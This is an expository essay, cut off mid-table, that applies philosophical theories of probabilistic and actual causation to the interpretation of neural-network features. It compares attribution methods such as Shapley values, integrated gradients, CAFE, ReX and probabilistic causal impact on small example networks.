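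An obvious statistical test for a causal law is that the effect is more probable with the cause than without it. Cartwright showed why this fails. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it even more strongly, and that most smokers exercise. Smokers may then have less heart disease than non-smokers, although smoking harms exercisers and non-exercisers alike. Her remedy was to compare only people who are alike in every other respect that matters to heart disease. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (2018), by Christopher Hitchcock, C causes E if and only if

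P(E | C & B) > P(E | not-C & B) for every background context B

A background context specifies which of the other causes of E are present and which are absent. Contextual unanimity is the requirement that the inequality hold in every background context.

Cartwright excludes from B anything that C causes. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, then smoking makes no difference among people with the same amount of tar, so holding the tar fixed would hide smoking's effect. Likewise, rain affects the forecast in N only through the hidden unit h, so if we held h fixed, rain would have no effect in any context. The contexts for a network's input should therefore consist of the other inputs, not the units between it and the output.

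In 1980, Brian Skyrms proposed the weaker condition that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none. In 1991, Ellery Eells kept the strict condition and based a classification on it. A positive cause raises the probability in every context, a negative cause lowers it in every context, and a neutral factor leaves it the same in every context. Everything else is a mixed cause. Strictly, rain is a mixed cause of N's forecasts, because its effect is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. But the term is more informative for a factor that promotes the effect in some contexts and hinders it in others, and rain never hinders it in N.

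These philosophers were writing about smoking, poison and radioactivity, and applying their definitions to networks extends what they proposed. The extension is simple for an input that is either 0 or 1. Once the context fixes every other input, a deterministic network leaves nothing to chance, so the difference in probability becomes a difference in output:

d(B) = f(1, B) − f(0, B)

Here f(1, B) is the output with the feature set to 1 in context B. We compute d(B) for every context in the reference class and check its sign.

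For rain in N, d(B) is 1 in one context and 0 in the other three, so rain fails the strict test and passes Skyrms's. The alarm has an effect of 1 in three contexts, but it also fails the strict test, because it changes nothing on nights when the rain and the blockage already produce the forecast. On the strict test, none of N's three inputs causes its forecasts, although those inputs alone determine them. In any network, a feature will fail the strict test if the other features can bring the output to its maximum without it. Strict unanimity is therefore a poor standard for networks, even if it suits laws of nature.

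Skyrms's condition is more usable. A designer can guarantee half of it in advance by building the network from ReLU units with no negative weights, because raising an input to such a network can never lower its output.

### The rare gene

John Dupré objected to both versions in 1984. Suppose that a few people carry a gene that makes smoking lower their risk of lung cancer. Smoking then prevents cancer in one context, so under either version it does not cause cancer. Few people would accept that conclusion on learning of the gene. In *Probabilistic Causality*, Dupré (1990) added that nobody can rule out such a minority, so a believer in unanimity has no good reason to think that smoking causes cancer and would have to concede the point to the tobacco industry's apologists.

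Dupré's alternative was to ask whether C raises the probability of E in a fair sample, meaning one in which the other causal factors are as common as in the whole population:

Σ_B P(E | C & B) × P(B) > Σ_B P(E | not-C & B) × P(B)

If smoking adds 10 percentage points to the risk for 999 people in every 1,000 and takes 5 points off for the remaining one, the average effect is still an increase of 9.985 points. A randomised trial can also test for a positive average effect, because random assignment should give both groups the same mix of contexts. A feature of a network passes the test if the average of d(B) is positive when each context is weighted by how often it occurs. Rain in N has an average effect of 1/4 if the four contexts are equally common, so it passes.

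Eells defended unanimity in *Probabilistic Causality* (1987), a reply to Dupré. He handled the gene example by treating causation as a relation between a cause, an effect and a population. Smoking is then a positive cause of cancer among people without the gene, a negative cause among carriers, and a mixed cause in the population as a whole. He dismissed the average effect as "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, Eells offered the difference between the two sides of Dupré's inequality as a measure of the "average degree of causal significance" in his 1991 book.

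Dupré replied that on this view we would almost never know which population our causal claims are about, since we would first have to find every factor that matters. He also pointed out that if 31 yes-or-no factors affect heart attacks, there are 2³¹ combinations of them, or about 2.1 billion, which is comparable to the number of people alive. Many combinations would contain nobody. If only the combinations that actually occur count, the birth of one baby with a unique constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

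Networks ease some of these difficulties. An investigator can compute d(B) even in an empty context, by running N in a context that no cellar has ever been in. The number of contexts remains a problem. With 31 yes-or-no inputs, each input has 2³⁰ contexts, just over a billion, so an investigator has to sample them. Suppose a feature's effect reverses in one context in a thousand, as with a rare gene. A random sample of 1,000 contexts has a 37 per cent chance of missing every reversal. Finding no reversals in a sample therefore doesn't establish unanimity, though finding one would refute it.

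Dupré also complained that it is arbitrary to care so much about reversals of an effect and not at all about changes in its strength. If unanimity matters, we could also require the effect to have the same size in every context, but very few features would meet that requirement. For a feature that is 0 or 1, d(B) is the same in every context only if the output is a fixed multiple of that feature plus a term that depends only on the other features. Neural networks are useful largely because they can compute functions that do not have this form.

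### An effect that changes sign

Cartwright had considered a harder case than the gene. Swallowing an acid poison may cause death, and so may swallowing an alkali poison, but swallowing both may do no harm. The simplest network with this pattern is the exclusive-or network:

X = a + b − 2relu(a + b − 1)

It outputs 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it predicts whether a staircase light is on, where a is 1 if the bottom switch is up and b is 1 if the top switch is up. Moving the bottom switch up turns the light on if the top switch is down, so d is +1 when b = 0. If the top switch is up, the same movement turns the light off, so d is −1 when b = 1.

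The bottom switch therefore fails both Cartwright's test and Skyrms's. Whether it passes Dupré's test depends on the population. If a proportion p of staircases have the top switch up, the average effect of a is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. This is +0.8 when p is 0.1, 0 when p is 0.5 and −0.8 when p is 0.9.

| Test | Rain in N, contexts equally common | Bottom switch in X, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartwright and Eells: d(B) positive in every context | Fails | Fails |
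| Skyrms: positive in some context, negative in none | Passes | Fails |
| Dupré: positive on average | Passes, with 1/4 | Passes, with 0.8 |

Eells had used a case of this form against Dupré. In his example, smokers have fewer heart attacks than non-smokers among people who exercise, but more among people who don't. On Dupré's view, whether smoking causes or prevents heart attacks would then depend on how many people exercise, which Eells found unacceptable. Dupré accepted this. Smoking might have protected the heart if our biochemistry had been different, and he saw no reason why our habits should have less influence than our biochemistry on what smoking does to us.

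Dupré's reply is reasonable for a public-health claim, which is about people as they live now. It needs more care when applied to a network, because the population is not part of the network. X has the same weights on every staircase, so its owner could measure an average effect of 0.8 for a in one town in March and −0.8 in another in June, even if the network had not changed.

Cartwright treated acid without alkali, alkali without acid, and the two together as separate factors, each with its own causal law. For X, this means giving the effect of the bottom switch separately for each position of the top one. This description is complete and correct, but giving it requires knowing that the effect depends on b. In a network with thousands of inputs, finding the features that change an effect in this way may take most of the effort.

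### Curves, averages and absolute values

Several standard tools for describing a model's general behaviour summarise the same differences d(B). These tools correspond closely to the philosophical definitions, though their developers did not design them as tests of those definitions.

An individual conditional expectation curve, which Alex Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows how the output for one input from a dataset changes as a single feature varies over its range and the other features stay fixed. For X, the inputs with b = 0 give a line rising from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, and the inputs with b = 1 give a line falling from 1 to 0. The two lines cross when plotted together, which makes the reversal of the effect visible. A feature passes the strict test on that dataset if every curve rises, and it passes Skyrms's test if some curves rise and the others are flat.

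Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves. For feature i set to the value v, over m inputs, it is

PDᵢ(v) = (1/m) × Σₖ f(v, Bₖ)

where Bₖ is the context supplied by the k-th input. For a feature that is 0 or 1, PDᵢ(1) − PDᵢ(0) is the average effect, so a rising partial dependence line corresponds to passing Dupré's test. If half the staircases have the top switch up, the line for the bottom switch is flat at 1/2. A flat line is also what a feature that the network ignores would give. Only the individual curves can tell the two apart.

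The individual curves don't show what distinguishes the inputs whose curves rise from those whose curves fall. Colouring the curves by the value of another feature can reveal this if the user chooses the right feature. With thousands of inputs, the curves also overlap so much that a few reversals may be invisible.

A third summary, common in software for Shapley values, is the mean absolute Shapley value. The user computes a feature's Shapley value for every input in a dataset and averages the absolute values. If the dataset itself is the background, the signed values would average to exactly 0, because every input serves as a baseline for every other, and swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign.

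Suppose the two switches are independent and half the switches of each kind are up. On the input (1, 0), X outputs 1, and its average output is 1/2. Fixing a alone leaves that average at 1/2, so a adds nothing if it is fixed first. If it is fixed after b, it adds 1/2. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 1/4. On the other three inputs, its Shapley value is 1/4 or −1/4, so the mean absolute value is 1/4. The table also covers the other two populations, with half the bottom switches up in each.

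| Staircases with the top switch up | Average effect of a | Average size of the effect | Mean absolute Shapley value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 1 | 0.41 |

The mean absolute value shows that the network uses the bottom switch even where the average effect is 0. But it is the same for the first and last populations, although moving the switch up usually turns the light on in one and off in the other. It also doesn't distinguish an effect that reverses between contexts from one that stays the same. A network that outputs a/2 also gives a mean absolute value of 1/4 when half the bottom switches are up, although a has the same positive effect in every context. In N, where no effect reverses and all inputs are equally common, the mean absolute values are 1/8 for the rain and 3/8 for the alarm, half their average effects. A bar chart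 of mean absolute values would look equally authoritative for N and for X, but a user could safely infer the direction of an effect from it only for N.

### Causal relevance and confounding

Hitchcock holds that Dupré and Eells disagree about how best to use the word "cause", not about the nature of causation. Both accept that smoking matters to cancer, and both can agree on what it does in each context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic notion is causal relevance, which requires only that a factor make some difference in some context. Rain in N and the bottom switch in X are both causally relevant, whatever their average effects.

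Naftali Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025), argues that the quarrel seemed so deep because there was no adequate theory of confounding. A confounder is a factor that biases the measurement of an effect, as exercise did in Cartwright's example. Variation in the effect from one context to another does not cause bias. Eells confused the two when he defended unanimity as a protection against spurious correlations. Investigators now use graphs with arrows from causes to effects to identify which factors they must hold fixed to remove confounding, usually far fewer than all the causes of the effect.

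Weinberger argues that an average effect is as legitimate as any other once an investigator has removed the confounding. In his example, exercise reduces the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for people with a family history of it and by 0.1 for everyone else. If a quarter of the population has that history, the average reduction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125. An unbiased study can measure this average even if nobody has thought of family history.

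Both phenomena can occur at once in N. Suppose that it rains on half of all nights and that the drain is blocked on one night in ten, whatever the weather. The alarm sounds only when a householder tests it, which happens on half of the dry nights and never in the rain. N then forecasts a flood on 50 per cent of dry nights and 10 per cent of wet ones. Because the alarm tests confound this comparison, someone reading the logs might wrongly conclude that rain lowers the forecast by 40 percentage points. If we instead set the rain to 1 and then to 0 on every night, leaving the drain and the alarm as they were, rain raises the forecast on the 7.5 per cent of nights with a blocked drain and a silent alarm, and never lowers it. Intervening removes the bias, but the effect of rain still varies between nights, since rain makes no difference on the other 92.5 per cent.

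Weinberger's diagnosis suits networks well. An investigator who sets the inputs directly has no confounding to worry about, so they can report both unanimity and averages instead of choosing between them. The direction of an effect still matters. Someone about to flip a light switch needs to know the sign of the effect in their own context, and Weinberger grants that effects in subpopulations are often worth measuring.

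An average effect can also mislead about a single case even when its sign is clear. Weinberger recalls Deborah Rosen's example of a squirrel that kicks a golf ball, making it less likely to reach the hole, but the ball goes in anyway. X gives a deterministic version. If the top switch is up on 90 per cent of staircases, moving the bottom switch up usually turns the light off, but on a staircase where the top switch is down, it turns the light on.

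### Features that never vary

Some features would make a difference if they changed, but they never change in the population being studied. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, asked why biologists single out genes as causes and treat the rest of the cell as background, although an organism needs both. Northcott, in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (2009), explains Waters's answer with the fruit-fly experiments of classical genetics. Many things can affect the colour of a fly's eyes, and all of them are potential difference-makers. In the experimental flies, only one gene varied, and its variation fully explained the variation in eye colour, so that gene was the actual difference-maker. By the same reasoning, *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* contrasts DNA, which mutates readily, with tRNA, which cells need to make proteins but which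 seldom differs between individuals.

Waters's distinction was made for biology, but it also gives a useful test for networks. A feature is a potential difference-maker if changing it would alter the output in some context. It is an actual difference-maker in a dataset if it also varies there and its variation accounts for at least part of the variation in the outputs. In the wet town, it rains every night, the alarms are always silent and one drain in ten is blocked, so N's forecasts vary only because of whether the drains are blocked.

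| Feature | Varies in the town? | Average effect of changing it from 0 to 1 | Mean absolute Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | Yes | 1 | 0.18 |
| Alarm | No | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rain | No | 0.1 | 0 |

The average effects cover potential difference-makers, because the calculation sets each feature to both values whether or not both occur. The Shapley values, computed with the town's nights as the background distribution, pick out only the drain, which is the one actual difference-maker. The alarm's Shapley value is 0, but the alarm will produce a flood forecast by itself the first time it sounds while the drain is clear.

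Waters believed that the distinction gives some causes a privileged status in reality and not merely in our interests, because what varies in a population is a matter of fact. Northcott objects that choosing the population both specifies the effect to be explained and restricts which alternative values of the causes are considered, so the choice partly determines what counts as the cause. In the fly experiments, a missing protein would also have changed the eye colour, but no fly in that population lacked the protein.

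The objection seems right, and for networks the choice of population can be as self-serving as the choice of a baseline or a foil. A company that tests its model only on applicants from one region can truthfully report that an applicant's region does not affect its decisions within that group, but this is no use to an applicant from elsewhere.

### The average effect of a concept

Researchers have applied the same averaging to concepts, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review, that don't correspond to any single input. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues defined a concept's effect as

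CaCE = E[f | do(concept = 1)] − E[f | do(concept = 0)]

where E is an average over the dataset. This is Dupré's comparison, though it reached machine learning from statistics, where its usual name is the average treatment effect. As with a prompt's angry tone, nobody can simply switch a concept in a photograph on or off, so Goyal and colleagues used image generators to approximate the change.

*CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, instead had people rewrite restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the food or the service, changed and the others stayed the same. Each pair gives the effect of the change in one context, and averaging over the pairs gives the effect in the dataset. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) later used a language model to write the altered texts. This is much cheaper than hiring writers, but if the language model changes a review's tone as well as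 its opinion of the food, the measured effect combines the effects of both changes.

Even with perfect rewrites, averaging can hide large effects. Suppose a classifier that predicts star ratings adds half a star for low prices in 60 reviews of cafés and subtracts half a star for them in 40 reviews of expensive restaurants. The average effect is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or a tenth of a star, so a reader would think price has a minor influence, even though it shifts every rating by half a star. Because collections like *CEBaB* contain individual pairs, a researcher can plot the whole range of effects as well as report the mean.

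### Effects that cancel within one input

A single input can also have effects that cancel each other. Weinberger discusses Germund Hesslow's standard example, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. The two effects may cancel, so that the pill has no overall effect on the risk.

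*CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related problem in neural networks. Its example is a medical model that usually predicts a lower risk of death when a patient's temperature is normal, but not when the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. An explanation that gives both features a score of 0 would hide their opposing effects on the prediction.

The staircase network illustrates the problem. X outputs 0 on both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Whichever switch moves first adds 1 and the other then subtracts 1, so each switch's Shapley value, which averages over both orders, is 0. Integrated gradients also gives both switches 0, because the output rises to 1 halfway along the line from the baseline to the input and then falls back to 0. Dejl and colleagues tested a network that computes the opposite of X and found that gradient times input, LRP, integrated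 gradients and two versions of DeepLIFT all gave both features a score of 0.

Their method, CAFE, gives each feature one score for its positive influence and another for its negative influence. It passes the two kinds of influence through the network separately. At each unit, it estimates what the positive contributions would have done without the negative ones, and vice versa. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much these cancelled effects count. When the setting is 1, each feature of the opposite network gets +1 and −1, and the network's constant term gets its own score.

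CAFE's scores depend on how a network does its arithmetic. The network relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) agrees with X on all four combinations of zeros and ones. On (1, 1), the contributions of a and b cancel inside both units, and CAFE at full sensitivity gives each switch +1 and −1, which happen to equal the switch's effects in its two contexts. In X as written above, each switch adds 1 directly and 1 to the inner unit, which the network then multiplies by −2. CAFE gives each switch +1 and −2, with +2 for the constant. Two scores per feature therefore describe opposing routes through one particular network. They can't replace a list of d(B) over contexts, which would be identical for the two networks.

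Occlusion, a simpler method, also works on this input. It moves one switch down and leaves the other up, which changes the output from 0 to 1, so each switch gets a score of −1. Dejl and colleagues didn't include occlusion in their comparison.

They ran a larger test on synthetic data, in which each numerical feature had a partner that could switch off its influence. They derived the expected scores from the rule that generated the data. On the smallest task with relu units, CAFE's typical error was 0.35 at full sensitivity, compared with 1.59 for Shapley values estimated by sampling and 3.18 for integrated gradients. The size of this advantage depends partly on how they chose to credit a feature that its partner had switched off.

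The gains were small on real data, where there are no expected scores to compare against. Dejl and colleagues instead measured how badly the scores predicted a network's response to altered inputs. With the smaller alterations, the best version of CAFE had an error of 11.64 on a set of home-loan applications, against 12.23 for sampled Shapley values. On a set of criminal-justice records, the errors were 10.73 and 10.75, and on census data a gradient-based version of SHAP did slightly better than CAFE. Counting cancelled effects in full was rarely the best setting on these datasets, perhaps because conflicts between real features are less clear-cut than one feature turning another off.

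### What "this feature drives the model" should state

The word "drives" can cover any of these claims, from making a difference in at least one context to raising the output in all of them. A usable statement specifies the output, the change in the feature, and the inputs tested. It also gives the shares of those inputs on which the change raises, lowers, or does not affect the output, and the average size of the effect. For the town where 5 cellars in 100 have a blocked drain and a silent alarm, the statement about N would be, "Changing the rain input from 0 to 1, while leaving the other inputs as they are, turns a dry forecast into a flood forecast for 5 cellars in 100 and never turns a flood forecast into a dry one."

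It should also state whether the feature varies in the data, since a feature that is constant there may vary once the model is in use. If the investigator sampled the contexts, it should give the number sampled, because 50 trials are weak evidence that something never happens.

Which of these figures matters most depends on who is asking. A water company deciding whether to install rain sensors across the town needs the average effect. A single householder needs the effect in her own cellar, which may even have the opposite sign to the average. An auditor looking for discrimination should start from causal relevance, the weakest claim. For example, a lender's model might add 50 points to the scores of women who apply for small loans and subtract 50 from the scores of women who apply for large ones. If half of all applications are for small loans, the average effect of sex is 0, even though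 sex changes the score of every woman who applies.

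## What happens when several inputs are each enough for the output?

On the night (1, 1, 1), it rains heavily, the drain is blocked and the alarm sounds. N forecasts a flood, and changing any one feature would not alter the forecast, so occlusion gives all three a score of 0. The gradient is also (0, 0, 0). Read literally, these scores mean that no feature contributed to the forecast, yet N outputs 0 when all three are absent. The scores also don't distinguish these features from one that the network ignores, which gets 0 too.

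### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates overdetermination with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same time. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so by Lewis's simple test, neither throw caused it to break. On (1, 1, 1), the alarm is like one rock, and the rain and the blockage together are like the other.

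The chains of dependence that Lewis allowed do not connect the rain to N here. The hidden unit h depends on the rain, since h would fall from 1 to 0 without rain, but N does not depend on h while the alarm is sounding.

In preemption, one cause acts first and stops the other from having its effect. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. Only Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown, so by the simple test her throw is wrongly not counted as a cause.

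Two networks can give the same outputs although one has overdetermination and the other has preemption. Compare N with

M = c + relu(a + b − 1 − c)

M and N give the same output on all eight combinations of zeros and ones, but they compute it differently on (1, 1, 1). In N, both routes to a flood forecast are active, and the last term subtracts the surplus. In M, the alarm lowers the input to the relu by 1, so the unit that responds to the weather outputs 0, which means the alarm preempts the rain and the blockage. Occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline run the network only on combinations of zeros and ones, so they give each input the same score in both networks.

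### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of an actual cause that covers such cases. Halpern later simplified it, and Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use this modified version. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X actually had the values x, and the outcome actually occurred.
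- **AC2:** There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been set to x′ while W kept its actual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary counterfactual test, applied to a set of variables instead of just one. Urbaniak and other recent writers call the variables in W "witnesses".

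On (1, 1, 1), changing only the rain, only the blockage or only the alarm fails AC2 for N, whatever we hold fixed. Changing the rain and the alarm together gives (0, 1, 0), on which N outputs 0. Neither change is enough alone, so {a, c} also meets AC3 and is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, {b, c} is an actual cause, but {a, b} is not, because N still outputs 1 on (0, 0, 1). By Halpern's convention, each part of a cause is also a cause, so the rain, the blockage and the alarm are all causes of the forecast.

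The witnesses affect which inputs count as causes in M, but not in N. If we hold M's hidden unit at its actual value of 0 and silence the alarm, M outputs 0. So the alarm is an actual cause by itself, and {a, c} fails AC3 in M because the alarm alone is enough. This matches the judgement that Suzy broke the bottle.

The verdict is useful to an engineer who wants to know which part of M produced the forecast. It would mislead a householder who wants to avoid the warning, because if she silenced the alarm, the hidden unit would switch on and M would still forecast a flood. For questions about inputs and outputs, we can allow only inputs as witnesses, which makes the causes in M {a, c} and {b, c}, as in N. If the inputs do not influence one another, the definition then amounts to finding the smallest sets of inputs that could together reverse the output.

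### Responsibility and sufficient sets

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to grade causes, which they called responsibility. A feature's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features we must change, while keeping the output the same, so that changing this feature would then change the output. If no such changes exist, its responsibility is 0.

On (1, 1, 1), the rain and the blockage each become decisive once we silence the alarm, so k is 1 and the responsibility is 1/2 for each. The alarm becomes decisive once we remove either the rain or the blockage, so its responsibility is also 1/2. On (1, 1, 0), the rain and the blockage are already decisive, and the responsibilities are (1, 1, 0), the same as the occlusion scores.

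*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with four yes-or-no inputs. The first input can reverse the output by itself, so its responsibility is 1. The second can do so only after two other changes, so its responsibility is 1/3. Responsibility falls as redundancy grows. If a spam filter needs three suspicious words to flag an email and the email contains nine, we would have to remove six others before any one word became decisive, so each word has a responsibility of 1/7. Bertossi notes that finding the smallest set of changes is computationally intractable in general, even when every feature is binary.

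A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. The minimal sufficient sets for N on (1, 1, 1) are {c} and {a, b}. To reverse the forecast, we must change at least one feature in each set, so each actual cause contains the alarm and one of the other two features.

With the zero baseline, the alarm has the largest Shapley value. It raises the output from 0 to 1 in every order except the two where it comes last, so its value is 4/6. In each of those two orders, whichever of the rain and the blockage comes second gets the credit. The Shapley values for the rain, the blockage and the alarm are therefore (1/6, 1/6, 2/3).

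Integrated gradients gives the same scores for N. Along the line (α, α, α), only the alarm has any effect until α reaches 1/2. From there to 2/3, all three features have a slope of 1. The output reaches 1 at α = 2/3, and every slope is 0 after that. The alarm's score is therefore 2/3, and the other two features score 1/6 each. The scores match only because of how N happens to handle fractional inputs. In M, the weather unit stays at 0 along the whole line, so integrated gradients gives (0, 0, 1).

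The three features have equal responsibility because changing any one of them removes the forecast only if another is changed too. The alarm has the highest Shapley value because it can produce the forecast alone, while the rain and the blockage can produce it only together. Although the alarm's Shapley value is two-thirds, the forecast would stay at 1 if an engineer trying to stop unwanted warnings fixed only the alarm, because the rain and the blockage would still be enough to produce it.

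### From actual causes to explanations

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, by Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues (2021), brought actual causality into the study of attribution. An ideal explanation in their sense is a minimal set of feature values that is both necessary and sufficient. It must contain an actual cause in every context where it holds and the output occurs, and it must guarantee the output in all contexts. Real models rarely have such explanations, so the paper measures how often each condition holds:

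- α, the degree of necessity, is the share of cases with the feature value and the output in which the feature value is a cause of the output.
- β, the degree of sufficiency, is the probability of the output when we set the feature to that value.

If all contexts are equally common, β in N is 1 for the alarm and 3/4 for the rain. If we count only changes to a single feature, α is 3/4 for the alarm and 1/3 for the rain. These values describe N across many nights, so they can't show that neither feature was decisive on (1, 1, 1).

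Mothilal and colleagues interpret LIME and SHAP as mainly measuring sufficiency, and methods that search for counterfactual examples as measuring necessity. They tested whether a feature was necessary by letting a search program change only that feature and counting how often it could reverse the model's decision. They tested sufficiency by keeping the feature fixed and letting the program change everything else. On three datasets about income and credit, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, the program found more reversals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three.

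Redundancy could explain part of this result, because a feature can strongly support a decision even when changing that feature alone would not reverse it. The program also had more features to work with when it changed everything outside the top three. In a hospital admission model with over 200 features, the methods differed in which features they ranked as most important. LIME gave the most weight to the patients' main complaints, SHAP to their demographic details, and DiCE, a counterfactual method, to the information recorded at triage.

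Chockler and Halpern found that Mothilal and colleagues had changed Halpern's definition of an explanation. Halpern requires some part of the explanation to belong to an actual cause, which may include other variables. Mothilal and colleagues require some part of it to be a complete actual cause. The difference matters when causes are redundant. In one example, three arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest that a single match would burn. The actual cause is all three matches together, so the first two can belong to an explanation under Halpern's definition, even though no part of that pair is a complete cause.

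The same happens in N. The alarm guarantees a flood forecast, so it seems a good explanation on (1, 1, 1). It satisfies Halpern's condition because it is part of the actual cause {a, c}, but the stricter condition would reject it because it is not a complete cause under the modified definition. Mothilal and colleagues use an older definition of a cause, which avoids this result in N by letting the other variables take values they did not actually have. With the rain removed, the forecast depends on the alarm, so the alarm counts as a cause by itself.

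Halpern's version has a practical advantage for image classifiers. Chockler and Halpern prove that if the input variables are independent and some change to them would alter the output, any minimal sufficient set also satisfies the necessity condition. A program can therefore search for these sets without identifying causes.

Under Halpern's definition, an explanation also depends on which contexts the person asking considers possible. If a householder already knows that the drain is blocked, rain alone explains the forecast to her, because rain guarantees that forecast in every context she considers possible. According to Chockler and Halpern, the same definition can explain absences, such as a scan classified as "no tumour", and rare events, such as a tumour, both of which other approaches have struggled with.

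### Sufficient and necessary pixels

ReX, an open-source tool by Chockler and colleagues, applies these ideas to images using only the classifier's outputs. It treats each pixel as a variable with two values, visible or masked, and checks whether the classifier keeps its original label when some pixels are masked. It ranks pixels by their estimated responsibility and uses the ranking to build a small set that produces the label when all other pixels are masked.

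Kelly and Chockler (2025) added two kinds of explanation to ReX in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels that changes the label when masked while the rest of the image stays visible. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. They proved that checking any of these explanations exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates them by adding pixels in order of responsibility until the conditions hold.

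They tested three classifiers on three collections of images, including about 4,000 photographs from ImageNet. They also replaced ReX's ranking of pixels with rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. For each ranking, the table gives the average share of the image needed to produce the original label, and the average share needed for a complete explanation with the same confidence as the whole image.

| Ranking | Sufficient for the label | Complete, with the original confidence |
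|---|---|---|
| ReX | about 4% | about 53% |
| LIME | about 14% | about 54% |
| Grad-CAM | varied widely | about 59% |

Grad-CAM needed about 2,561 pixels for a sufficient set on one classifier and 30,465 on another, while ReX needed an average of 2,173 across all three classifiers. ReX found the smallest sufficient sets, but it was designed partly for this purpose, and all three rankings needed about half the image to recover the original confidence.

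A sufficient set may also support the label only weakly. In a photograph of a wash basin, a tiny group of pixels was sufficient for the right label, but the classifier's confidence was 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. The pixels were sufficient only in the sense that no other label scored higher. The complete explanation raised the confidence to 0.757, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat".

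A set of inputs that is sufficient against a masked background may not be sufficient against another background. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a classifier labelled "ladybug", the same label it gave the whole photograph. When they restored no more than 20 further pixels, the label changed to a kind of newt. This cannot happen with N, because adding rain, a blockage or an alarm never lowers its output. To rule out such changes, Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of sufficient explanation that must hold in many contexts, which is much harder to guarantee.

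With overdetermination, a complete explanation can be confusing. On (1, 1, 1), the complete explanations are {a, c} and {b, c}, the same sets as the actual causes. A householder who saw only {a, c} would learn about the rain and the alarm but not the blockage, without which the rain contributes nothing. The two sufficient sets, {c} and {a, b}, show more clearly how the inputs produce the forecast. A tool that reports only one set of either kind leaves out at least one relevant input.

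### Averaging over possible causes

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, something either is a cause or is not, and determining which can require a search through every combination of causes and witnesses. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search with an average. They call the resulting score probabilistic causal impact (PCI).

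Their main example is a bank that checks only men's credit and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been refused too, so by the simple test neither her gender nor her credit is a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan had she been a man, so her gender is an actual cause. There is no similar witness for her credit, which her gender preempted, as the alarm preempts the weather in M.

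To compute a PCI score for a feature, a program repeats these steps many times:

1. It draws a set of possible causes that includes the feature, and a set of witnesses.
2. It draws alternative values for the possible causes.
3. It runs the model with the possible causes at their actual values, and again with the alternatives. The witnesses and any random noise stay the same in both runs.
4. For a yes-or-no outcome, it counts a success if the first run reproduces the actual outcome and the second does not.

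The score is the share of successes, multiplied by the probability that a randomly drawn set of possible causes includes the feature.

Urbaniak and colleagues applied the method to a version of the bank with random exceptions, in which 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men have their credit checked. For Alice, gender scored 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without the witness, credit scored higher, at 0.240 against 0.210 for gender. For Bob, a man refused because of bad credit, credit scored 0.119 and gender 0.019.

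One criticism of SHAP is that it divides Alice's refusal about equally between gender and credit. This criticism applies to questions about how the bank reached its decision. But the original bank approves an applicant only if he is a man with good credit, and this rule treats the two inputs symmetrically, so no method that uses only inputs and outputs could tell which one was decisive. An investigator would have to look for the credit check inside the bank's procedure, and a neural network's hidden units rarely correspond to anything so easy to name.

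We can also compute PCI for N on (1, 1, 1). Suppose there are no witnesses and the program is equally likely to draw any of the seven non-empty sets of features. Three of these sets would reverse the forecast: {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. The rain and the blockage each appear in two of them and the alarm in all three, so the scores are (2/7, 2/7, 3/7). If the program drew only single features, all the scores would be 0. The user chooses which sets to draw and should report that choice with the scores, just as they should report the baseline with a Shapley value.

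| Measure on (1, 1, 1) | Rain | Blockage | Alarm | What the number records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Effect of removing the feature alone |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How few other changes make the feature decisive |
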